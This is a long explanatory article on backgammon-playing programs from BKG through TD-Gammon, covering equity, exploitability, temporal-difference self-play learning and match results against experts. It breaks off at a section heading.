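# Backgammon programs and why they are hard to exploit: TD-Gammon, GNU Backgammon and eXtreme Gammon

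## Backgammon, equity and what it means to exploit a player

Backgammon is a board game in which two players each race fifteen checkers along a track of twenty-four narrow triangles while trying to obstruct the other. They roll dice to determine how far they can move, then choose which checkers to move. Since the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned the game by playing against itself, the strongest computer players have relied on neural networks. These programs now make fewer mistakes than the best humans, but they still make some, and how much an opponent could win by seeking out those mistakes is a separate question from how well a program plays on average.

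### The rules

The triangles are called "points", and each player numbers them from his own side. Points 1 to 6 form his home board, and his 24-point, at the far end, is the opponent's 1-point. Under the standard rules in Anthon's *GNU Backgammon Manual*, each side begins with two checkers on its 24-point, five on its 13-point, three on its 8-point and five on its 6-point. Checkers only move towards lower numbers, so the two sides travel in opposite directions and have to get past each other. A player who has brought all fifteen checkers into his home board may start bearing them off, and the first to bear off all of them wins.

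On each turn a player rolls two dice and moves one checker for each number, or a single checker for both. A player who rolls doubles plays each number twice, for four moves in all. A checker cannot land on a blocked point, which is one that holds two or more opposing checkers. A lone checker on a point is called a blot. An opponent who lands on a blot hits it and sends it to the bar in the middle of the board. Its owner cannot move any other checker until it has re-entered through the opponent's home board, and loses the turn if both numbers rolled lead to blocked points there.

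Three more terms come up constantly:

- A **prime** is a row of consecutive blocked points. A checker directly behind a prime of six cannot pass it, because every number on a die leads to a blocked point.
- An **anchor** is a point that a player holds in the opponent's home board. It guarantees him a landing place when the opponent hits him.
- A **backgame** is a defence that holds two or more such points at once and waits for a late hit while the opponent brings his checkers home. In a superbackgame, the extreme form, most of the defender's checkers are back there.

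A plain win earns one point. If the loser has not borne off any checkers, he loses a gammon, worth two points. If he also has a checker on the bar or in the winner's home board, he loses a backgammon, worth three. The doubling cube multiplies these values. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake. The opponent can pass and lose the current stake, or take and play on for twice as much. If he takes, he owns the cube and only he may double next. The rules set no limit on redoubles. In money play, where every game counts separately, most players also use the Jacoby rule, under which gammons and backgammons count as plain wins unless a player has doubled.

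### Equity

Equity is the number of points a player wins on average from a position. Suppose White, with no cube in play, would win 55 games in 100: 40 plain wins, 14 gammons and one backgammon. Of his 45 losses, 35 are plain and ten are gammons. He wins 40 + 28 + 3 = 71 points and loses 35 + 20 = 55, a net gain of 16 points in 100 games, so his equity is +0.16 and Black's is −0.16. If another legal move would have led to +0.20, the move White chose was an error of 0.04 points, or 40 mEq (thousandths of a point).

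Cube decisions are also measured in equity. Passing a double loses one unit, the current stake. A player who takes and wins a quarter of the games, with no gammons on either side, loses 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1 unit on average. Taking and passing are therefore equally good at a 25 per cent chance of winning, before counting gammons or the value of owning the cube.

Owning the cube can change which checker play is right. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026), which describes an open-source backgammon program, gives an example from 2022 in which Zdenek Zizka, one of the world's top players, owned the cube and had to choose between hitting and running. In the analysis by eXtreme Gammon, a commercial program that players widely use as a referee, running won more games (70.9 per cent against 67.9), won more gammons and lost fewer. Running also had the higher cubeless equity, which ignores the cube, at +0.531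 against +0.428. With the cube included, hitting was better, at +0.723 against +0.656, so running was an error of 0.067.

### Why every position has a true value

In backgammon, both players see the whole board, and whatever one wins the other loses. The only chance comes from dice with known odds. In principle, one could work backwards from finished positions, averaging over the rolls and taking the best choice for whichever player is to move. Every position therefore has one correct value and at least one correct move, and neither player needs to bluff or randomise as in poker. The players have identical starting positions and each roll a die to decide who moves first, so the fair value of a whole game is zero.

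The unlimited cube complicates this a little. Strehl notes that analysts have constructed positions in which redoubling back and forth forever seems correct, and that the average may not exist there, although nobody has formally proved this. In ten million test games between PureTD and GNU Backgammon, an older open-source program, one game reached a stake of about 134 million points and accounted for 84 per cent of all the points won and lost. Strehl capped each result at 128 points, and any figure in points per game requires some such limit.

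### How a program chooses a move

Nobody can carry out the backward calculation for the full game because it has too many possible positions. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) puts the number at over 10<sup>20</sup>. A program instead uses an evaluator, usually a neural network, that estimates the equity of a position without looking ahead.

At 0-ply the program lists every legal move for the roll, applies the evaluator to each resulting position and plays the move with the highest estimate. At 1-ply it goes through the opponent's possible rolls for each candidate move, finds the reply that the evaluator rates best for each roll, and averages the results. At 2-ply it adds its own next turn, and so on. Open Sage, another open-source program, numbers the same searches one higher, so its "2P" setting is a 1-ply search.

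The number of positions a program must evaluate rises steeply with search depth. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, but 3-1 and 1-3 are the same roll, so there are 21 distinct rolls: six doubles, each with probability 1/36, and fifteen others, each with probability 2/36. Tesauro estimated about 20 legal moves per roll, so a 0-ply decision takes 20 evaluations and a 1-ply decision takes 20 × 21 × 20 = 8,400. A 2-ply decision takes about 3.5 million, unless the program discards unpromising moves early. Strehl has since measured the branching factor, the number of positions one full turn can lead to, over 100,000 games of self-play. He found 397 without the cube and 752 with it, while the usual figure for chess is 30 to 40. A backgammon program therefore cannot make up for a poor evaluator by searching deeply, the way chess programs long did.

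### Performance Rating

The common yardstick for accuracy is eXtreme Gammon's Performance Rating:

PR = 500 × (total equity lost) ÷ (number of unforced decisions)

A PR of 1.0 means an average loss of 0.002 points per decision, so lower is better. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body requires a PR of 4 or less for the title of Grand Master and 2.5 or less for Super Grand Master. Only two living players hold the higher title. Players generally regard a PR below about 2 as superhuman. PureTD scores 0.80 with no look-ahead.

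A PR of zero means only that eXtreme Gammon found no errors, because the program does not count a mistake that it would also make. PR is also an average over the positions that happened to come up.

### Exploitability

Exploitability concerns the worst possible opponent. For a fixed program P,

exploitability of P = (average points per game that the best possible opponent wins from P) − (fair value of the game)

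and in backgammon the last term is zero. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), on games with hidden information, uses the same definition: what a best-responding adversary wins beyond the game's value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the quantity over the two seats. Since backgammon's seats are alike, that comes to the same thing. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. The "best possible opponent" here need not play well in general. He only has to be the one who wins most from P.

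Ordinary strength is a poor guide to exploitability. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, Timbers and colleagues set a learned agent against a nearly perfect one. The learned agent lost 0.72 per game, only about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won from it. They also point out that programs of very different strength can be equally exploitable. A best response beats a strong chess program with a single losing line every time, just as it beats a program that always resigns.

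Computing exploitability exactly requires traversing the entire game, which is infeasible for backgammon, but one can search for a good exploiter instead. Once P is fixed, its replies are part of the environment, so the opponent faces a single-player problem to which ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The opponent's winnings are only a lower bound on the exploitability of P. When Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own chess program, they beat a version saved early in its training but none of the later ones. They attributed the failure to a lack of signal, since an exploiter that never wins has nothing to learn from. *NashDreamer* (2026) likewise treats a best response that falls short in its own tests as a failed search rather than as evidence of safety. A backgammon program that no one has beaten may therefore still be exploitable.

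### Where an opponent's winnings come from

Although nobody can compute the exploitability of a backgammon program, one can say exactly what it consists of. Let V be the true equity of a position for the opponent, assuming perfect play by both sides from there on. At the start V is the fair value of the game. At the end it is the number of points he has actually won or lost. His result is therefore the starting value plus every change in V along the way, and those changes have only three sources:

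- **The dice.** Before a roll, V is the average of its values after each possible roll. Luck moves it up or down but adds nothing on average.
- **The opponent's decisions.** His best choice leaves V where it is. Any other choice lowers it by the size of his error.
- **The program's decisions.** The program's best choice also leaves V alone, and any other raises it by the size of the program's error.

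Adding these up and averaging over many games gives

opponent's expected gain = fair value + program's expected errors − opponent's expected errors

where both error totals run over the positions that this particular pairing produces. Errors count at the stake in force, so a slip of 0.04 with the cube on 4 costs 0.16 points.

This result is a case of the performance difference lemma of reinforcement learning, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The lemma compares two ways of playing. The gap between their results equals a sum of "advantages" over the states that the second visits, where an advantage is how much better or worse an action does than the first way of playing would from the same state. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization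 in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) derives a two-player version, in which the states are those that both players' choices generate together. Backgammon is the case of this version in which players alternate turns and later rewards are not discounted.

Published results fit the identity well. Without look-ahead, GNU Backgammon has a PR of 2.21 and PureTD has 0.80. The gap of 1.41 is 0.0028 points per decision, and PureTD won 0.085 points per game, which is what that gap would yield over 30 decisions. With GNU Backgammon at 1-ply, the gap shrinks to 0.45 and the winnings to 0.027, which again corresponds to 30 decisions. Tesauro's figure of 50 to 60 moves in a normal game gives a similar count of 25 to 30 turns per side. The two counts agree only roughly because PR leaves out forced moves and includes cube decisions.

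A program's error total therefore depends on its opponent, because each opponent leads it into different positions. Between ordinary opponents the difference seems to be small. Strehl had eXtreme Gammon analyse 1,000 games between PureTD and GNU Backgammon at 1-ply, and the PRs were 0.86 and 1.21, against 0.80 and 1.27 when each program played itself. The intervals overlap in both cases. But neither program was trying to steer the other into unusual positions. Kakade and Langford point out that, in training, a measure averaged over the states a player normally visits is barely affected by what he does in states he seldom reaches. A PR from self-play is likewise barely affected by errors in rare positions, and an opponent trying to exploit the program would seek out those positions.

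A worst-case guarantee does not help either. Kakade and Langford quote a standard bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) on the loss from relying on an approximate evaluator, where ε is the evaluator's largest error on any position and γ is the discount on future rewards. In backgammon γ is 1, so the bound is infinite.

The other consequence is a limit on how the opponent can exploit the program. If he plays perfectly, his own error term is zero and he gains all the equity the program loses through its errors, so the program is exploitable by at least that amount. To win more, he must choose cleverly between equally good moves or deliberately play worse ones to reach positions that the program misevaluates, which is called steering. Each bad move loses him its full equity at the current stake, whether or not the program later errs. He gains from these moves only if the extra errors he provokes are worth more,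 on average over the dice, than the equity he gave up.

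## From hand-written rules to TD-Gammon, 1977 to 1998

Before backgammon programs used neural networks, programmers already worried that an opponent could steer a program into positions it played badly. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University and a former world champion of correspondence chess, wrote BKG, the strongest backgammon program of the 1970s. In July 1979 it played a public match against the new world champion. In *Computer Backgammon*, Berliner (1980) recalled worrying that an expert might play strangely and draw the program into unusual positions where it would blunder seriously.

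### Berliner's BKG

BKG did essentially no searching, which makes it a 0-ply program. Berliner wrote its evaluator by hand from features that players look for, such as blots exposed to a hit, the strength of a blockade and the lead in the race.

A single feature could take many attempts. Berliner's *BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (1977) describes how the program came to measure the danger to a blot. At first it treated all blots as equally exposed. Berliner then made it check whether an opposing checker was in front of the blot, and later how many of the 36 rolls would hit from that distance. The 1977 version took seven pages of code. It went through 40 ways one checker can hit another, checked that the landing points in between were open, and allowed for rolls that hit two blots at once. For blockades, Berliner computed a table of every arrangement of up to seven blocked points within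 twelve spaces of a checker, with the number of rolls the checker could still play.

A feature that matters in one kind of position may not matter in another. A blockade, for example, is worthless once the two sides have passed each other and the game has become a race. Berliner first dealt with this by sorting positions into classes, each with its own formula, but the formulas gave inconsistent scores to positions near the border between two classes. If a blockading position scored higher than an almost identical race, the program would delay the race as long as possible, even when racing was right. Berliner called this the blemish effect. Any program that plays the highest-scoring move is at risk of it, because it favors positions that its evaluator overrates.

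His remedy was a sum of the form

V = A<sub>1</sub>F<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2</sub> + … + A<sub>n</sub>F<sub>n</sub>

where each F measures a feature and each A, an "application coefficient", sets how much that feature counts at the current stage of the game. The coefficients change slowly and smoothly from move to move, so no sharp borders remain. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, reports that the new method raised BKG's score on textbook problems from 45 to 66 per cent. Its share of the points against the best commercial machine rose from 56 to 78 per cent. The new versions contained only 15 to 20 per cent more information about backgammon, so Berliner credited most of the gain to the smoother function.

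Tests in 1977 had already shown which kinds of position were hardest to capture in rules. BKG solved all five problems on bearing off in a pure race, where it could use precomputed tables, but only 2 of 11 on bearing off while opposing checkers were still in the way. On eight backgame problems it scored 41 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for choosing at random among the plausible moves. Berliner wrote that the program had no specific understanding of the backgame. He also proposed that a program could record which classes of position a particular opponent misjudged and steer later games toward them.

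### The match against Villa

BKG 9.8 played Luigi Villa of Italy in Monte Carlo in a match to seven points for a purse of $5,000. It won 7–1 in five games. No program had beaten a reigning world champion at a board or card game before.

Berliner openly acknowledged that BKG had been lucky. In the third game it accepted a double that it should have passed. It was losing until Villa had to leave two blots while bearing off, and BKG hit the second. In the fifth game it gave up a backgame and had to race from behind. Over the next twelve turns each, it rolled 31 pips more than Villa (a pip is one space of movement). Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 pips. The difference over 24 rolls therefore has a standard deviation of about 21 pips, and a swing this large in the program's favour should happen about one time in fourteen. This still raised its winning chances to only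 about 20 per cent. It then rolled a double six and took off its last four checkers.

When Berliner went through the games several weeks later, he found that BKG had missed the best play in 8 of its 73 unforced decisions, while Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. He also had BKG choose a move in each of Villa's 80 unforced positions, and it chose the same move as Villa in 51. In the other 29, Berliner judged BKG's move clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and did not think he was a strong enough player to judge the remaining 21. He considered Villa the better player and told him so after the match.

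A match to seven points is too short to show reliably which player is better. Berliner thought a good intermediate player would beat a world-class player in about a third of such matches. Before the match, Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, gave it a 35 to 40 per cent chance of winning, and the bookmakers' odds implied 40 per cent.

The match also did not test Berliner's fear that an opponent would lure the program into strange positions. He reported that this never happened, and he thought an opponent could have punished most of BKG's errors only a small percentage of the time. But Villa had won his title only the day before, may not have taken a robot that bumped into things seriously at first, and had only five games to discover what the program misjudged.

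### Neurogammon

Neural networks offered a way to avoid tuning every coefficient by hand. In *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on a large set of positions that a human expert had scored. The networks reached an intermediate-to-advanced level. Tesauro then built Neurogammon at IBM, with six networks for choosing moves at different stages of the game and a seventh for the doubling cube. He trained them on the records of 400 games in which he had played both sides, treating the move he had chosen in each position as the best one. Their inputs were the raw board and a few hand-made features that encoded expert concepts.

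Neurogammon won the backgammon tournament at the first Computer Olympiad in London in 1989. Game AI Forum's *1st Computer Olympiad, Backgammon* lists it with five wins out of five, and the second- and third-placed programs with three each. Tesauro rated Neurogammon's play as strong intermediate, well short of the best humans.

Training a network to imitate experts has a built-in limit, because the network also learns their mistakes. Tesauro also had no firm standard to train towards. He noted that experts had substantially revised their ideas about backgammon over the previous twenty years, and now thought many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously were wrong.

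### TD-Gammon's network

TD-Gammon needed no expert games. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, asked whether a network could learn backgammon from nothing but the results of games against itself. He first gave it only a plain description of the board:

- For each of the 24 points and each player, four input units encode the number of checkers there. That makes 24 × 2 × 4 = 192 units.
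- A few further units record the checkers on the bar, the checkers already borne off and whose turn it is.

The inputs feed a single layer of "hidden" units, 40 of them in the best network of this kind. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The output units do the same with the hidden units' values. Because of the squashing, the value of holding a point can depend on where the other checkers are, and nobody has to write rules for this. Without it, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, the kind of fixed formula that Berliner had found too crude.

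The full program has four outputs, one each for a plain win by White, a gammon by White, a plain win by Black and a gammon by Black. Tesauro left out triple-value backgammons because they are rare. If the outputs are w, g, w′ and g′ in that order, White's equity is w + 2g − w′ − 2g′.

The network did not learn to use the doubling cube. Tesauro added cube decisions afterwards by feeding the network's estimates into a theoretical formula from the 1970s. Such a formula requires accurate estimates, whereas choosing a move only requires ranking the candidates correctly.

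### Learning by TD(λ)

Training begins with random weights. The program plays both sides and always makes the move it rates best, a policy known as greedy self-play. The first games often last several hundred or even several thousand turns, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play.

After each turn the program adjusts its weights by a rule called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. TD stands for "temporal difference", the change from one prediction to the next. For a single output Y, the rule is

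w<sub>t+1</sub> − w<sub>t</sub> = α (Y<sub>t+1</sub> − Y<sub>t</sub>) × Σ<sub>k=1…t</sub> λ<sup>t−k</sup> ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub>

Here w is the weights, Y<sub>t</sub> is the prediction at turn t, and α is the learning rate, a small number that scales each step. The gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>Y<sub>k</sub> gives, for every weight, how fast the prediction for position k changes as that weight increases. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a new prediction error also corrects the predictions for earlier positions.

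Suppose the network gives White a 0.50 chance of winning and, one turn later, 0.62. The surprise is 0.12. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7 in his first experiments, so each weight moves by

- 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 times its gradient at the position valued at 0.50,
- 0.7 × 0.012 = 0.0084 times its gradient at the position before that,
- 0.7 × 0.0084 ≈ 0.0059 times its gradient one position further back, and so on to the start of the game.

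If a weight has a gradient of 0.2 at the most recent position and 0.3 at the one before it, the corrections for these two positions would raise the weight by 0.0024 + 0.0025 = 0.0049. In a simpler program that stores a separate number for every position, each gradient is 1, so the estimate of 0.50 would become 0.512 and the estimate for the previous position would rise by 0.0084. In a network, positions share weights, so the correction also changes the estimates for similar positions.

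White may have rolled well, in which case much of the 0.12 was luck and the old estimate of 0.50 was fine. The rule cannot distinguish luck from a poor estimate, so learning depends on small steps and many games for the luck to cancel out. Tesauro had warned that a task with this much noise from step to step might be difficult to learn.

At the end of the game, the actual result z, which is the only information from outside the network, replaces the next prediction. If λ were 1, the predictions in between would cancel out, and the corrections for a position would add up to α(z − Y<sub>k</sub>) times its gradient, ignoring the small weight changes during the game. The program would then compare every position directly with the result. If λ were 0, it would compare each position only with the next one. At 0.7, the share of an error passed back falls below 3 per cent after ten turns. The result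 therefore affects the network's estimate of an opening position mainly indirectly, through its predictions for the middle of the game.

Tesauro pointed out at the time that the network might settle on predictions that fit its own play but are far from optimal, because its predictions determine its moves and those moves produce the positions from which it learns. The convergence proofs of the day did not rule this out, because they covered only simple linear networks and programs that store each position separately, and they assumed that the player's way of choosing moves stayed fixed.

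### Results without expert knowledge

Tesauro measured his networks' progress by playing them against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial backgammon software. Human beginners could beat it about 40 per cent of the time and experts about 75 per cent. The untrained networks won about 1 per cent of their games.

After 200,000 games of self-play, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation, the network with 40 hidden units won 66.2 per cent. Tesauro also trained networks with the same inputs on more than 15,000 positions from expert games, and the best of these won 59.4 per cent. When the two played each other for 10,000 games, the self-taught network won 55 per cent. It also split 10,000 games evenly with Neurogammon, which had the advantage of hand-made features. Samples of that size are accurate to about one percentage point, so these results are much more reliable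 than those from the matches against humans.

The weights showed some recognisable backgammon ideas. One hidden unit responded mainly to who was ahead in the race. Another responded to Black's chances of a successful attack, with positive weights for Black's home-board points and for White checkers on the bar.

The two training methods also led to different styles. The networks trained on expert moves tended towards blocking, as strong humans do, but this often led them into backgames and positions with a prime on each side, which they could not evaluate properly. The self-taught networks tended towards running and tactical play. Tesauro suggested that a learner that imitates an expert may get into situations it cannot handle, while one that learns from experience at least learns to handle the situations its own strategy creates. This advantage depends on the opponent, however. An opponent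 can choose to play a backgame even if the program would have avoided one, and a program that avoids backgames in training has had little practice against them.

Surprisingly, the self-taught networks played the early part of the game well and the late part worse, although positions near the end should be easier to learn because the outcome is only a few moves away. Tesauro attributed this to the board encoding and the design of the network, which apparently mattered more than the distance to the end of the game. Researchers went on to study why self-play worked at all in backgammon, since theory gave so little reason to expect it.

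### What the hand-made features added

Tesauro then gave the self-play networks all of Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs. The best network had 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights, and it trained for more than a month on more than 300,000 games. It won 73 per cent of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60 per cent against Neurogammon.

The comparison overstates the effect of the features because the new network was also twice as large and had trained for longer, and both changes helped in Tesauro's other experiments. Still, he treated the features as the decisive addition. Tesauro (1994), in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, describes the network without them as a strong intermediate player and the latest version with them as extremely close to the world's best. The famous TD-Gammon was therefore not wholly self-taught, because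 a person had chosen many of the features that it learned to weigh from its own games.

TD-Gammon used the extra features from version 1.0 onwards. Version 2.0 trained for much longer than version 1.0 and had a 1-ply search, which Tesauro counted as 2-ply. Version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games, and version 3.0 had 160 hidden units and about 50,000 weights.

### Matches against experts

TD-Gammon narrowly lost each of its four best-known series against leading players:

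| Date | Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1992 | 2.0 | Kit Woolsey, Joe Sylvester and other top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 | 0.41 |
| By early 1995 | 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| 1998 | 3.0 | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 | 0.25 |

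The program probably improved across the first three rows, but the scores are not enough to establish the steady progress towards equality that they suggest. The last column assumes an estimated standard deviation of about 2.5 points for a single game. With the mix of wins and gammons in the earlier example of equity, the figure would be 1.3 without a cube and 2.7 if every game were played for double stakes. Many real games end with a pass for one point, and a few reach stakes of four or more.

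On that assumption, all four results are within one standard error of zero. The gain of 0.23 points per game between the first series and the third has a standard error of about 0.5. Version 1.0 could have been as good as its opponents and lost 13 points through bad dice, and version 2.1 could have been half a point per game worse than Robertie and still finished almost level. Detecting an edge of 0.05 points per game with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 games. Humans cannot play that many, and a human who tried to steer the program into its weak positions would have had the same trouble telling from the score whether the strategy was working.

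The 1998 match, held at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, consisted of 100 games over three days to reduce the effect of luck. Davis and Tesauro each analysed it in detail afterwards, and both thought that TD-Gammon might have played at a superhuman level apart from one terrible cube decision in game 16, when it redoubled to 8, losing 0.9 points of equity. If that figure is per unit of the stake, which was 4 before the redouble, the decision lost 3.6 points on average, nearly half the margin of defeat.

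### Robertie's and Woolsey's judgements

Expert players could judge TD-Gammon's strength better from its moves than from its scores, because the scores also depended on the dice. Robertie, a two-time world champion, estimated that version 1.0 would lose 0.20 to 0.25 points per game against world-class players. He estimated losses of 0.3 to 0.4 points for Berliner's BKG, 0.66 for the best earlier commercial program, and well over a point for most commercial programs. By version 2.1, he thought the gap to the best humans had shrunk to a few hundredths of a point. According to Tesauro, Robertie would have made the program the favourite in a long session because it never gets tired or careless. The only real problems he saw were minor errors in endgame technique and in its use of the doubling cube.

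Woolsey, whom players ranked among the best in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games and checked the difficult moves with computer rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times. He concluded that TD-Gammon's positional judgement was far better than his own. He was most impressed by its choices between bold and safe plays, which he considered central to the game. Both men's verdicts are stronger evidence than the match scores, although neither man could be expected to notice an error that every expert of the time would also have made. Some of TD-Gammon's moves that looked wrong to experts later changed how they played the opening.

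Woolsey said he could still outplay TD-Gammon at building up a home board when no opposing checkers are in contact, and at bearing in against an anchor, which means bringing one's checkers home past a point the opponent holds there. In such positions a human can often calculate the better play, while TD-Gammon relied on an overall estimate of the position. *the neural net backgammon programs*, a web page on game-playing programs, describes the same weakness in the programs that followed TD-Gammon's method. BKG, which used hand-written rules instead of a trained network, had also done badly on contact bear-offs. Tesauro expected that searching one turn deeper would remove many of these errors, and writers of backgammon books were already using such searches to find the right move in certain endings.

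## Why self-play worked in a dice game: the explanations of 1995 to 1999

In 1995 Tesauro proposed several reasons why TD-Gammon learned so well from its own games, most of which concern backgammon rather than the learning rule. They address how the program came to play well, not whether an opponent could exploit it.

### Dice and varied training positions

Without dice, a program that always plays its highest-rated move against itself repeats the same game until its weights change. It may then learn only a small part of the game, and Tesauro warned that it could settle on a terrible strategy whose flaws never show up in its own games. Researchers had already found such problems in self-play programs for checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice lead to different positions from the first roll, including many that the program would not have chosen.

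Boyan (1992), in *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies*, independently reproduced Tesauro's results and also trained networks to play tic-tac-toe. Plain self-play was enough for backgammon. He expected self-play in tic-tac-toe, which has no dice, to get stuck repeating one drawn game, so he trained those networks against a simple program that made some of its moves at random.

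However, the program still chooses the moves, and some kinds of position remain rare despite the dice. Boyan quotes Robertie's observation that TD-Gammon 1.0 played poorly in backgames and other positions with an unusually long race. Robertie thought these positions had come up too rarely for the program to have learned yet to judge them differently.

Dice can also hinder learning, because a very lucky or unlucky roll can push an estimate the wrong way. In 1992 Tesauro suggested averaging over all possible rolls before each correction, but TD-Gammon learned well from the single roll that came up.

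### Games that always end

TD-Gammon's training depended on the results of finished games. In a game without dice, two untrained networks might repeat the same cycle of moves forever, unless the rules forbade it, and learn nothing. Backgammon checkers only go backwards when an opponent hits them, and the dice break up repeated patterns, so even random play reaches a result. Backgammon also has no draws, so every game produces a winner for the network to learn from, as Boyan noted.

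### Small changes in position, small changes in value

The true equity of a backgammon position is an average over all the ways the dice could fall. Moving one checker by one point usually affects only some of those outcomes, so the equity changes only slightly. In chess, every position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, and moving a pawn by one square can turn a win into a draw. Tesauro presumed that this makes the true values in chess harder to learn. A small network gives similar estimates to similar positions, which works well when their true values are also similar.

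Boyan argued that a backgammon player can improve its strategy in small steps, with each new idea building on earlier ones, whereas in some chess endgames a learner gets no reward until it has found a complicated sequence of moves.

### Simple ideas first

Tesauro found that the first concepts the network learned in training were all ones that a linear evaluator, a plain weighted sum, can express. Such an evaluator can represent "blots are bad" and "points are good", but it must give a point the same value wherever the other checkers are. The 7-point, for example, blocks the opponent early in the game and gives a player's own checkers a safe place to land, but it is a liability once all the player's other checkers are home.

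In its first few thousand games, the network learned to bear off checkers, hit blots, avoid leaving its own blots exposed and make new points. According to Tesauro, these ideas alone are enough to play better than a typical human beginner. The network could then learn the exceptions to these ideas from games that already made some sense.

Boyan's results support this and also show how much the exceptions matter. He trained a network with no hidden units, which can only represent a linear function, and it played about as well as his hand-written program. That comparison overstates the network's strength, because the hand-written program was also largely linear, so the network could predict its moves well. Against a self-taught network with 20 hidden units, the linear network lost a 500-game match by 0.85 points per game.

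### Absolute and relative error

Tesauro also had to explain how TD-Gammon could choose moves so well when its equity estimates were so inaccurate. They were commonly wrong by 0.1 points or more, while choosing between good moves often requires much finer distinctions. He answered that the program only has to rank the moves correctly.

Suppose a program is choosing between two moves:

| Move | True equity | Program's estimate | Error in the estimate |
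|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | +0.31 | +0.11 |
| B | +0.17 | +0.27 | +0.10 |

Both estimates are too high by at least a tenth of a point, but the program still correctly chooses A. It would choose B only if it overrated B by at least 0.03 more than it overrated A.

Tesauro argued that errors like these usually are similar. All the candidate positions come from the same starting position by moving a few checkers, so they look alike to the network, and it tends to misjudge them by about the same amount. If each estimate has a typical error σ and the two errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error in the difference between them is

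σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 0.10, this is 0.14 if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 0.02 if ρ = 0.98. The true equities of the two moves in the table differ by 0.03, so a program with normally distributed errors would choose the wrong move about 42 per cent of the time with ρ = 0 and 7 per cent with ρ = 0.98.

More accurate estimates can lead to a worse choice. Tesauro's 1992 paper gives an example with two moves whose true winning chances are 84.6 and 84.0 per cent. A network that estimates them at 84.2 and 84.3 per cent picks the wrong move, while one that estimates them at 71.9 and 62.1 per cent picks the right one.

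The errors do not cancel if the network misjudges the feature that distinguishes the moves. Boyan describes a position in which his network was hopelessly behind in a pure race and needed to bring its last checkers home to avoid losing a gammon. Instead, it made a new point in its home board, which is worthless in a race. It ranked Boyan's two preferred moves 9th and 15th out of 30. The candidate positions looked similar, but the network overrated only those with the new point.

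To fix this, Boyan divided the evaluator into twelve networks and chose between them according to the state of the race. The combined program played this position sensibly and beat his single networks by about 0.2 points per game. Berliner had found that boundaries between separate evaluators can cause errors, so Boyan also tried blending the networks' outputs.

Searching further ahead also indicates how often the ranking was wrong. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver tested LGammon, a program built along the lines of TD-Gammon. A 1-ply search chose a different move from 0-ply play in 24 per cent of positions and won 0.25 more points per game. A game of 25 to 30 turns would have six or seven changed moves, worth roughly 0.04 points each. So although shared errors explain how an inaccurate evaluator can play well, the evaluator still made many mistakes that a search could correct.

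### Learning by mutation and selection

Tesauro did not vary the properties of backgammon one at a time, so his explanations do not show how much each contributed. But if the game itself makes self-play effective, a much cruder learning method should also make progress. Pollack and Blair (1998) tried such a method in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. It used no temporal-difference learning and did not calculate how each weight should change.

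Their network was close to Tesauro's early design, with 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights. Its single output was only a score for ranking moves, and training never compared it with the result of a game. The procedure was:

1. Start with a "champion" network whose weights are all zero.
2. Create a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights, with a typical change of 0.05 per weight.
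3. Play the two against each other in pairs of games, using the same dice for both games of a pair and reversing the order of play.
4. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move each of the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. Otherwise, leave the champion unchanged.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Pollack and Blair moved the champion only 5 per cent of the way towards a winning challenger, because the challenger might have won by luck. If the games were independent, a challenger exactly as good as the champion would have a 31 per cent chance of winning at least three out of four. They raised the requirement to five out of six after 10,000 rounds and seven out of eight after 70,000, which on the same assumption would reduce that chance to 11 per cent and then 3.5 per cent. They also reduced the effect of luck by using the same dice for both games of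 a pair.

They measured progress against Pubeval, a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The champion won none of its games at first, about 33 per cent after 20,000 rounds and 40 per cent after 100,000. Their best networks reached about 45 per cent. When they repeated the experiment ten times with the same schedule, only one new network was competitive. They then made the test harder only when challengers were passing it more than 15 per cent of the time, and all ten runs produced competitive players. The method could learn backgammon, but it was sensitive to how strictly they selected challengers.

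### An opponent of the same strength

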